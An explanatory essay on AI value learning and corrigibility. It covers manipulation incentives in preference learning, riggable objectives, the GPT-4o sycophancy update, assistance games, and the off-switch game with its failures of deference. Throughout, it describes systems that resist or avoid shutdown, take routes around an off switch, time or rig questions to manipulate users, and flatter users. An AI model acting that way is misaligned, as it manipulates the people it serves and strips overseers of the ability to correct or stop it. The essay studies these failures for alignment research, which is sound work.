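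Some of this is reasonable for heating. It is much harder to accept for a language model's political slant, since few raters could put a price on it and a developer might not want to pay them based on that price. More fundamentally, the payments only address lying. If Ana honestly expects to want salad this evening and is wrong, her report will still be wrong under a scheme that rewards honesty.

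A service can sometimes reward accuracy with influence instead of money. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) studies a navigation service whose users report how likely a road is to be congested. The service later checks their reports against sensors and gives accurate users more influence. The scoring rule must be chosen carefully, because some rules reward exaggeration. Suppose a user gets full influence if her report is within 0.2 of the truth (1 for a jam, 0 for a clear road), half if it is within 0.5, and none otherwise. If she thinks a jam is 60% likely, reporting 0.6 gives her an expected influence of 0.3, while reporting 0.8 gives her 0.6.

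Hao and Duan instead reduce each user's influence in proportion to her squared error. If she believes 0.6, her expected squared error is 0.24 when she reports 0.6 and 0.28 when she reports 0.8, so she does best by reporting honestly. They also prove that the median, although it resists lying, can keep producing avoidable errors indefinitely because it never gives full weight to the most accurate user.

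This works for traffic because there are road sensors to check against, nearly 40,000 of them in California alone. There is nothing similar for checking what Ana values. A developer could score her forecasts of what she will order, but that would reward her for correctly predicting that she will order pizza, whether or not she wants to be someone who orders it.

### Written criteria with learned weights

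A different approach is to let people's words decide what counts and use evidence from comparisons only to decide how much. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's constitution into 329 separate criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. Their experiments used the 89 that varied enough to matter or that they wanted to adjust. An AI judge scores an answer on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum:

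reward = weight 1 × score 1 + weight 2 × score 2 + …

The researchers had three open models rank sets of answers using the constitution as a guide, then fitted the starting weights that best reproduced each model's rankings. They could then change any weight by hand, select the answers that scored highest under the new reward and train the model on them.

Being able to read the fitted weights helped the researchers find and correct an unwanted preference. The constitution discourages sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, but the weights fitted to rankings made by Google's Gemma model rewarded it. The researchers saw that the weight for sycophancy was positive and replaced it with a penalty. In an ordinary reward model, the preference would have gone unnoticed among billions of parameters. They tested the trained models by asking them to rate the same text after a user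 said they liked it or disliked it. The penalty greatly reduced the difference between the two ratings, even for types of text that the training had left out.

The written criteria also limited the effect of biased labels. Gaebler and colleagues altered some preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Models trained with ordinary reward models picked up much of this bias, while those trained with the reward built from written criteria picked up little. One criterion measured whether a model treated men and women differently, but none measured which group benefited, so the reward could not directly favour stereotypical recommendations.

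Readable weights don't remove conflicts between values. When the researchers raised the weight on fulfilling requests, the models became more helpful but also more willing to help with harmful requests, so somebody still has to choose the balance. The rankings came from AI models, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with the inconsistent human raters that Ghafouri and colleagues studied. The researchers also selected from a fixed set of answers, and a model under stronger optimisation might score well on the criteria without behaving well. Anything missing from the list of criteria remains outside the researchers' control, the weakness Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identified in incomplete objectives.

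Gaebler and colleagues also tried fixing the sign of each weight in advance, so that the data could reduce the weight of a desirable quality to zero but not make it negative. Ana's assistant could use the same rule. Suppose healthiness is the only criterion on its list on which salad and pizza differ. After Ana's thirty tired evenings, an assistant that ignored tiredness would conclude that salad is worth about 1 less to her than pizza, and would start to avoid healthy food. If her remark about healthy eating fixes the sign as positive, the weight stops at zero and the assistant treats the meals as equal. This is still wrong if she puts health first, but it does less harm than avoiding healthy food.

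The rule's drawback is that it treats a remark as certain when the same remark counted for only a factor of 1.5 in the earlier calculation. If Ana puts taste first and was just being polite about salad, she could order pizza on every rested evening for a year and the weight would stay at zero, unless somebody had put taste on the list.

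## Updating the objective as evidence comes in

The calculations so far take Ana's orders and remarks as given. But an assistant that works for her every day keeps learning while it acts, and its actions affect what it learns. It decides which dishes to offer her, and whether and when to ask what she wants.

### Dewey's rule

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey gave a rule for acting while the objective is still uncertain. The system picks the action with the highest expected value, which it calculates like this:

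value of an action = sum over histories of P(history | past, action) × [sum over reward functions of P(R | history) × R(history)]

A history is a complete record of what the system does and observes up to some final date. P(history | past, action) is the chance of that history, given everything so far and the action under consideration. R(history) is the value that one candidate reward function, R, assigns to the history. P(R | history) is how probable R would be given all the evidence in the history.

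The system therefore judges each possible future by what it would have learned by then, instead of by its present estimate. The essay *Value learners & wireheading* explains why this matters with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to someone who may be at home or at work. Suppose the right address is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and finding out where the person is reduces the total by 0.1. Either address is worth 0.5 by the drone's present estimate, so finding out first seems to be worth only 0.4. Under Dewey's rule, finding out first is worth 0.9, because the drone will then go to the right place.

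### Asking when the answer will be convenient

The rule leaves the choice of P(R | history) to the designer, and a careless choice gives the assistant a reason to manipulate Ana. Suppose the designer decides that whatever Ana answers becomes the objective. Pizza is easy to get right, so the assistant scores 10 if she says she puts taste first, but only 6 if she says she puts health first. She gives the taste-first answer 80% of the time in the evening and 30% of the time at lunch. The assistant's expected score is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 if it asks in the evening and 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2 if it asks at lunch, so it waits until the evening, when she is tired.

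The assistant is maximising its objective correctly. Both R and P(R | history) depend only on the history, so adding up the terms in the square brackets gives each history a single score. As *Value learners & wireheading* points out, a rule for changing the objective in response to evidence is mathematically equivalent to a fixed objective. This one gives a higher score to a history in which Ana gives the taste-first answer. The essay suggests testing such designs by asking whether the system would gain from pressing a magic button that rewrote people's brains. Ana's assistant would gain 0.8 from a button that made her always give the taste-first answer.

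*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) lists ways a system could do this without a button. It could time its questions for when people are tired, choose whom to ask, use ambiguous words or leading questions, or bribe and threaten people. At the extreme, it could take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

An agent could also refuse to ask which objective is right. In Armstrong's example, an agent thinks its job is equally likely to be baking cakes or killing people, and it can produce either one cake or three deaths. It has worked out that if it asks, it will be told that baking cakes is right. Asking is therefore worth 1, for one cake. If it doesn't ask, it remains evenly split between the two objectives, so killing three people has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Because this is higher, the agent kills three people without asking.

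### What a correct learner does

If a Bayesian learner already knew what answer it would get, it would have updated its belief without asking. More generally, its belief before a question must equal the average of its possible beliefs afterwards, weighted by how likely each answer is. Suppose Ana's assistant starts out thinking she is equally likely to put taste first or health first. If she puts taste first, she gives the taste-first answer 85% of the time in the evening and 55% at lunch. If she puts health first, she still gives the taste-first answer 75% of the time in the evening and 5% at lunch. The overall rates are then 80% in the evening and 30% at lunch, as before.

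| Time of question | Belief in taste first after a taste-first answer | After a health-first answer | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 53% | 38% | 50% |
| Lunch | 92% | 32% | 50% |

The assistant can't expect its choice of when to ask to move its belief in either direction, but it can choose the time when Ana's answer will be more informative. If the wrong meal scores nothing, ordering pizza without asking is worth 5. Asking in the evening is also worth 5, because pizza remains at least as good a bet as salad whatever she says. Asking at lunch is worth 5.6. The assistant that treated her answer as final expected 9.2 from asking in the evening, but measured by what Ana really values, it would also have averaged 5.

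Armstrong's general requirement, which he called "conservation of expected ethics", is that no action may change the expected probability that a given set of values is correct. He then found that this isn't enough. Suppose an agent thinks cake and its alternative are equally likely to be the right thing to make. It can make either three of the easier one or one of the harder one, but doesn't yet know which is easier. It expects to score 1.5, because it will make three of the easier one, which has a 50% chance of being right. If it learns that the right one is the harder one, its expected score falls to 1. It would therefore rather not learn this, even though its overall belief that cake is right would stay at 50%. Armstrong's stronger condition requires the expected probability to stay unchanged given any fact the agent might learn, such as "cake is easy". He said it wasn't clear how to design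 an agent that meets this condition, and that the condition might be too strong to be useful.

No real system can examine every possible history, so it must approximate, which causes further trouble. A system that plans only a week ahead, for example, will care tomorrow about a day that it ignores today. By today's standards its future self has the wrong goal, so the system has a reason to prevent the change. *Value learners & wireheading* concludes that value learners of Dewey's kind have attractive properties but "do not play well with approximation".

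### Paying the system to accept a change

Armstrong's second remedy doesn't require the system to hold correct beliefs about values at all. It makes the system indifferent to whether its objective changes, an idea he first developed for shutdown buttons. When an approved signal replaces reward function u with v, the system's new objective becomes:

v − (the v it expects if the change happens) + (the u it would have expected if the signal had failed)

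Suppose the assistant is pursuing taste first and expects to score 10. Ana's answer switches it to health first, where it expects 6. Its new total is 6 − 6 + 10 = 10, the same as before, so it gains nothing by asking in the evening, avoiding the question, or persuading her to give a particular answer. After the switch, the −6 and +10 are constants that don't affect its choices, so it tries to satisfy a health-first Ana as well as it can.

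This works for any pair of reward functions with bounded expectations, and the designer doesn't need to know how probable each one is. But before the switch, the system acts as if the switch will never come. The night before Ana changes the assistant's objective to health, it would spend her whole week's food budget on a slightly better pizza. Armstrong accepted this as a consequence of indifference. He also cited the problems that the system may not preserve the machinery that updates its values and may build helper systems without it.

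An indifferent assistant also has no incentive to learn Ana's values. The designer can add a reward for learning, but then the assistant is no longer exactly indifferent. Armstrong thought the size of this effect would at least be easy to calculate.

### Objectives that the system can't influence

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, defined two conditions that a learning process should meet. It is unriggable if the reward function the system expects to end up with, averaged over the possibilities, is the same whatever the system does. It is uninfluenceable if facts about the world settle how probable each reward function is, so that the system's actions can only help it discover those facts. In symbols, where μ stands for a possible world:

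P(R | history) = sum over worlds of P(R | μ) × P(μ | history)

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. For example, suppose a child asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. Becoming a banker scores 10 and becoming a doctor scores 1. If the parents are sure to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If the mother will say banker and the father doctor, it is riggable, because the child can pick a career by picking a parent. If each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other, the process is unriggable because the choice of parent doesn't change the odds, but the child can still influence it because that choice can change the answer.

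An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards, so that it plays white but is rewarded if black wins, or the reverse. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent will swap anyway, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

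Riggable processes are worse because they can lead to a certain loss. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, under either career. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 beats the 1 point from asking the father, even though asking her is worse under both careers. Armstrong and colleagues proved that every riggable process can produce this kind of loss after some relabelling of its reward functions.

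One way to remove a system's incentive to tamper with the evidence about its objective is to define the objective by what would have happened under a fixed default policy. If a system is told to maximise the reward that someone will write down and put in an envelope in an hour, it has an incentive to write the note itself. It doesn't have that incentive if it is told to maximise the reward the person would have written if the system had been switched off, because a forged note is no evidence of what the person would have written.

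They tested this in a small simulated grid, where each step reduced the score by 0.1 and the default was to ask the mother. When both parents would say doctor, the ordinary learner went straight for the banker's money without asking. It estimated its score at 4.9 because it still considered the two careers equally likely, but its true score was −0.1. The counterfactual learner went straight for the stethoscope and scored 0.9. When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary learner asked the father because he was closer. It estimated its average score at 5.2, but by the mother's standard it averaged 2.45, compared with 5.0 for the counterfactual learner.

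For Ana, the objective could be whatever she would have said at lunch. If the assistant asks her in the evening, her answer is only evidence about her lunchtime answer. Choosing lunch is a normative assumption, and the mathematics works just as well if the designer chooses eight in the evening.

Armstrong and colleagues also warned that if people can modify the learning process while the system is running, it will "almost certainly be riggable". To avoid this, designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking, and then give up the ability to fix mistakes, which is a serious drawback when the human model is probably wrong. Neither condition ensures that the objective is a good one. For example, a designer could permanently set the assistant's objective to collecting five-star ratings from Ana. The assistant couldn't change that objective, but it would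 have a strong incentive to influence Ana into giving high ratings.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into a version of the ratings problem with GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update that reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025 and made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

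OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

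OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

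The user trial was a poor check on the ratings because it relied on much the same evidence: thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that had learned to win approval would score well on both. The testers' unease was more useful because it didn't depend on users' approval.

Training made GPT-4o more likely to give highly rated answers, whatever had earned the rating, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it planned to manipulate anyone. Even without such a plan, this training is enough to produce the same result as the assistant that treats Ana's answer as final, because in both cases the feedback is the goal instead of evidence about the goal. We can't tell from this case how much of the damage the ratings caused, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that separates their effects.

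OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the numbers look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with flattery that people later regret. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

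### Assistance games

An assistance game is a formal model in which a person and a machine act in the same environment and share one reward function, which only the person knows at the start. The machine tries to infer that function from what she does. The reward depends on what she wants, not on her feedback, so the machine can't raise it by tricking her into approving of bad work. Her goal is fixed before play begins, so within the model the machine can't influence it.

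Until recently, researchers had solved such games only when there were fewer than twenty possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block, by either of them, earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

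A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warned that such an assistant could earn more reward by stopping the person from building. In their method, a neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. A search then uses those predictions to compare possible actions, much as the chess and Go program AlphaZero searches through moves.

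The assistant also needed a human model to train with. Models that assumed people build almost optimally worked far too fast. One finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Models that only imitated people predicted individual moves well but built too slowly because their small errors accumulated. The best compromise combined imitation with planning. With this simulated partner, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the partner's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert cut them only to 241.

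In the study with real people, each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone and with each of three helpers. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. If it built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

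This is good evidence that a machine can learn a complicated goal while helping with it. It is much weaker evidence about learning values, because the researchers told people which house to build, so nobody had to decide what they wanted or had a reason to misreport it. The training program also had the plan, so it could score the assistant by the true goal, which no program can do for Ana's dinners.

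Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models similarly. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. This would give the assistant a reason to ask clarifying questions, which training on single answers discourages. They did not compare their assistant with one trained by full RLHF, which doesn't fit the building game easily.

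### Goals that change partway through

People's goals often change. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) allow the person to want something different in every round. They give the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee for repeated assistance games. Over many rounds, the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false.

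Progress towards that level may be slow. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the average shortfall after 10,000 rounds is about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It falls to about 0.01 if the person and the assistant agree beforehand on a code that lets the person signal a change of strategy through her actions. The guarantee also assumes that the person follows an algorithm of her own and that the assistant sees the true reward after every round. Ana would have to rate each dinner honestly by her real values, which assumes away most of the difficulty. The guarantee also requires that her goals not depend on the assistant's earlier actions, so it excludes systems that change what people want.

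Robotics researchers have tried more practical methods. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) had a robot help a person cook one of up to 30 recipes without being told which one. The robot tracks which of the person's past actions could belong to the same recipe. If someone making a salad picks up chocolate and no recipe fits any more, the robot infers that the goal has changed. It then looks for earlier steps that may still be useful, starting with those that many recipes share, such as chopping. It also does the widely useful jobs itself, which leaves the person with steps that reveal the new recipe. This steers the person towards whatever will distinguish the recipes, unlike Ana's assistant, which chose its question to get a particular answer. The robot identified new goals faster than three other methods.

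That robot still needs a complete list of recipes. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose list of goals can change. A person steers a robot arm with a joystick while a language model looks at the scene and proposes likely goals. If the arm has just opened the oven, the model might add "put food in the oven". The system uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal based on how well the person's movements fit it, and blends its own help into the arm's movement. If the movements fit none of the goals, the person gets full control back. In a study with 12 people, participants spent less time steering and were more satisfied than with existing methods. A similar safeguard would have helped with Ana's eighteen dinners, when the assistant grew confident because indifference wasn't on its list.

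These systems track a person's current goal, but they have little ability to distinguish a new goal from a mistake. If the cook picks up the chocolate by accident, Ghose and colleagues' robot may infer that she has changed recipes. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) explicitly assumes that people act rationally, make no mistakes and keep to one task. The error matters little with the cook, because her next few actions will correct it. But when Ana orders pizza one evening because she is tired, her later orders may fit a new goal and a repeated mistake equally well.

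## Keeping the system open to correction

If the assistant mistakes a lapse for a new goal, Ana can correct the mistake if the assistant lets her. A system defers when it lets a person approve, reject or stop an action instead of acting on its own estimate. A machine with a fixed goal, such as fetching coffee in Russell's example, usually has a reason not to defer, because it can't achieve the goal once somebody has switched it off.

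### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that a machine will accept correction if it is uncertain what the person wants. In the game, a robot considering an action can act at once (disabling its off switch if necessary), switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know how much the action is worth to her.

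In Russell's example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth the average, 10, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice will like the idea and approve, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, so Rob asks.

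Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when the person chooses rationally, asking her first is never worse than acting without asking or doing nothing. It is strictly better whenever the robot has any uncertainty, however small, about whether the action is good or bad for her. The result requires the robot to treat a refusal as evidence about what she wants. If the off switch were triggered at random, asking would only mix the results of acting and doing nothing, and the robot would do at least as well by picking the better of the two.

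### How mistakes remove the reason to ask

Alice may answer wrongly because she is tired, embarrassed or mistaken about what she will enjoy. Suppose she gives the wrong answer a fraction e of the time. The bookings she would like contribute 18 to Rob's average and the ones she would dislike contribute −8, so asking is now worth

18 × (1 − e) − 8 × e = 18 − 26e

This is more than 10 when e is below 8/26, about 31%. If she errs more often than that, Rob does better to book without asking.

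If Rob then learns enough about Alice to be sure that the booking is worth between 5 and 15, booking is still worth 10, but asking is worth 10 × (1 − e), so any chance of error removes the reason to ask. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives a case in between, where the range is −10 to 90.

| What Rob thinks the booking is worth | Booking without asking | Asking, if Alice never errs | Asking, if she errs 10% of the time | Error rate above which Rob won't ask |
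|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 15.4 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 36.4 | 1.2% |
| 5 to 15 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0% |

Misreporting therefore weakens deference in two ways. It makes Alice's answers less reliable, and it can also make Rob confident enough in his estimate to ignore them. Suppose this hotel is really worth −20 to Alice, but Rob reached the range of 5 to 15 because she likes to say that she enjoys luxury. She would be right to refuse, but Rob's range contains no negative values, so he can only take her refusal as a mistake.

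The assistant that ignored Ana's tiredness would be almost as hard to correct. After thirty evenings, its estimate of the odds that she puts taste first was 1.2 million to 1. Each time she chooses salad over pizza, those odds are divided by 2.7, so she would have to choose salad fourteen times in a row to bring them back to even.

A constant error rate is a harsh assumption, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used noisy rationality instead. In the original hotel example, with β = 0.1, Alice answers wrongly about 14% of the time, mostly when she hardly cares. Asking is then worth about 16.5, compared with 14.4 if the same share of errors fell at random. When the robot's belief about the value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to ask is

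σ² × (average rate at which approval rises with value) − |μ| × P(the person overrules its best guess)

As the robot learns, σ² shrinks towards zero, leaving only the second term, which is never positive. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

Some loss of deference is acceptable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would be irresponsible for a driverless car to show a big red off switch to a toddler travelling alone, because the car's estimate of what to do is already reliable and the toddler's choice contains almost no information. But a system with a wrong model of humans can also conclude that an adult's choice contains almost no information.

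This could easily happen on Ana's tired evenings. Salad is worth 1 more to her than pizza on the mistake account and 1 less on the comfort account, but on both she chooses pizza 73.1% of the time. Suppose the assistant thinks the mistake account is 60% likely. Compared with ordering pizza, ordering salad without asking has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Letting her choose has an expected value of only 0.269 × 0.2, or about 0.05, because she picks salad just 26.9% of the time. The assistant is quite uncertain about what she wants, but it has no reason to ask, because any answer she gives is equally likely on both accounts.

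### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide what to do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, developed this into an objection called the problem of fully updated deference. The following example illustrates it with invented scores.

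1. A system thinks three objectives are equally likely to be the one people really have. It would score 10 by pursuing the right one and 0 by pursuing either of the others, so acting on a guess is worth 3.3.
2. People move to switch it off. It expects that they would then pursue their real objective themselves, less skilfully, and score 6. Letting them do so is better than guessing.
3. But it could also stay on, study people until it knows which objective is right, and then pursue that one. Even if the studying costs 1, this is worth 9.
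4. Eventually it will have all the evidence worth collecting. It will then average over whatever uncertainty remains and pursue the result as a fixed goal.
5. It can foresee this from the start, so it has a reason to resist being switched off now.

These scores are all the system's own estimates. If people's real objective isn't one of the three, the 9 is wrong and the people reaching for the switch are right. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The machine has a reason to listen to people while it is uncertain about the colour, but loses that reason once they tell it the colour is red.

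A designer can't avoid this problem by making the system believe that people's behaviour reveals nothing about their objective. The system was willing to hand over control in step 2 only because it expected people to act on their real objective, and if they do, it can learn about that objective by watching them.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reproduces an exchange in which Russell replied that the paperclip machine needs a prior that gives zero probability to everything except paperclips. He also pointed out that staying on to observe is itself an action, so the system should ask about that too if it might do harm, for instance by using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Yudkowsky answered that a system stops looking for evidence when more of it isn't worth gathering, which can happen long before the system is certain. He expects any learning rule people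 now know how to write to end up far from human values.

Other defenders of the approach argue that fully updated deference is a weak objection to uncertainty about values. If the system's prior includes people's real objective and the system reasons correctly, then when it concludes that it can serve them better by staying on, it is probably right, and switching it off would be a mistake by people's own standards. The remaining risks are that the prior is bad and that developers will select systems for getting things done rather than for having accurate beliefs. Both are serious problems, but designers would face them anyway.

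Christiano agrees that the objection depends on whether the learning procedure is right, but he thinks that makes it a good objection. Uncertainty makes a system defer to people only until it has enough evidence, so somebody still has to write a procedure that gives the right answer with unlimited data. Many researchers wanted correctable systems so that they wouldn't have to solve that problem first. This is his easy goal inference problem again, and the earlier results on identifiability support him, because more data alone won't solve it. He is more optimistic if systems are far from having effectively unlimited data, or if a system can learn the narrower goal of staying under people's control.

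Russell's other defence was that a system whose objective is 0.1% off would still give people 99.9% of the possible benefit. That holds if the 0.1% measures lost benefit, but not if the objective is right about nearly every outcome and badly wrong about one, as with the railway controller that Cross and colleagues described.

### What the guarantee assumes

Neth argues that the off-switch result fails even before a system has learned all it can. The result relies on the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The theorem applies to agents that maximise expected value and are certain they will update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

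Real systems may meet neither condition. Designers might want a cautious system that gives extra weight to the worst case, but such a system can prefer to avoid evidence because it might be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is also too slow for large problems, and an agent that sees any chance of updating wrongly will sometimes calculate that it does better by refusing free information.

A system can also listen to someone without deferring to her. In Neth's case with a range of −10 to 90, suppose Alice's answer is wrong 2% of the time and she refuses. The chance that she would like the hotel is now only 16%. But the hotel is worth 45 on average if she likes it and −5 on average if she doesn't. Booking is still worth about 2.8, so Rob takes her refusal into account and books anyway.

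Neth accepts that this can be reasonable if Rob's prior is reasonable. But uncertainty was supposed to protect people from a designer's errors, and that protection now depends on the designer choosing a good prior. These examples show that deference isn't guaranteed, but they don't show that it would be rare. For example, with the original range of −40 to 60, Rob would keep asking even if Alice were wrong a quarter of the time.

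Deference can also fail when the person makes no mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that helps someone delete files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the deletion code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

| Her system | Older code | Newer code |
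|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, her best policy is to approve only on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1 on average. If it runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues proved that giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, can make the assistant defer even less. Deference is safe in their model if she knows everything the assistant knows, which is unlikely with a very capable system.

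### Correction in one round

A person can sometimes correct a system through her actions, if it correctly infers why she chose them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies a person and a robot who take turns building a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already in place. The person may want two more at the side, or one at the side and one on top, which makes an L.

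Suppose the robot starts with a 25% belief that she wants the first shape, and she puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted the first shape would always do this, and someone who wanted the L would do it half the time, so the robot's belief rises to 40%. Because that is still below half, the robot puts the last block on top and completes the L. It would also have completed the L if she had started on top. Whenever the robot's initial belief is below a third, nothing she does can get her the first shape, however rational the robot thinks she is.

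Their solution is a robot that assumes she is choosing her moves to inform it. Someone who wanted the L would put her block on top, because that leaves no doubt about the shape. The robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean the first shape, and it reaches this correct conclusion from any starting belief that doesn't rule that shape out.

The proof needs a known list of goals and, for each goal, a distinct signal that the person can send without losing anything. It also assumes that both players start with the same beliefs and, in the limit, reason perfectly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method only on the block example. They suggest that it makes robots more responsive even when people aren't trying to teach, but Milli and Dragan found that assuming deliberate teaching could make a robot's inferences worse. The method would suit Ana poorly at eight in the evening, when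 the assistant would interpret a tired choice of pizza as a deliberate message.

### Ways to preserve deference

The designer could set a floor on Rob's uncertainty. Suppose Rob must keep a 20% belief in the original range of −40 to 60, however much evidence supports 5 to 15. Booking is still worth 10, but asking is now worth 11.6 − 13.2e, so Rob asks as long as Alice errs less than 12% of the time. However, the floor can make Rob's beliefs less accurate. If the narrow range is right and Alice errs 10% of the time, each question leaves her worse off by 1 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that the loss from extra uncertainty grows with the number of options. A floor also doesn't help with possibilities the designer left out, or with questions like Ana's, where the answer isn't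 informative.

A more natural way to keep a system uncertain is to give it a richer model of what people might care about. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) found that robots with irrelevant features in their model obeyed more than they should have, while robots with missing features obeyed too little and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. It therefore proposed a trial period in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model, given each order alone, would have led it to take the same action. If the model often would have led to a different action, it is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this helped robots with missing features and did no harm to the others.

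A second option is to penalise the system for acting without asking. With a range of 5 to 15 and 10% error, a penalty of just over 1 is enough to make Rob ask. But the penalty has to grow with the stakes. If Rob thinks a world cruise is worth between 500 and 1,500 to Alice, asking loses 100 in value on average, so a fixed penalty of 5 would make it ask about sandwiches but book the cruise without asking. A penalty large enough to make Rob ask about the cruise would also make it ask constantly about lunch. The penalty also depends only on whether the system asks, so the assistant could still wait until Ana is tired and likely to agree.

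Developers can apply a similar penalty during training. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Christiano's suggestion that rewarding deference and penalising shutdown avoidance during training could make deference stable. The system would then have a reason to defer that doesn't come from uncertainty, but developers would still have to check that it defers outside training.

The remaining option is to require the system to defer whatever its estimate. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows why this might be necessary. In one of its games, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one either 2 or −50, with equal probability. One system in ten has a sign error that turns the −50 into +54. A faulty system takes the risky action whatever anyone tells it, and the possible loss is so large that no strategy gives the person a positive result on average. If a hard-coded rule makes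 every system shut down on command, the person can order the safe action, stop any system that disobeys, and get 0.9 on average.

The rule works only if the system can't avoid it. When Carey added a route that bypassed the off switch, the faulty system took it. A large reward for shutting down made the working systems shut down too, which made them useless. Compensating the system for the reward it would lose, as in Armstrong's indifference method, failed when avoiding the switch brought even a trivial gain.

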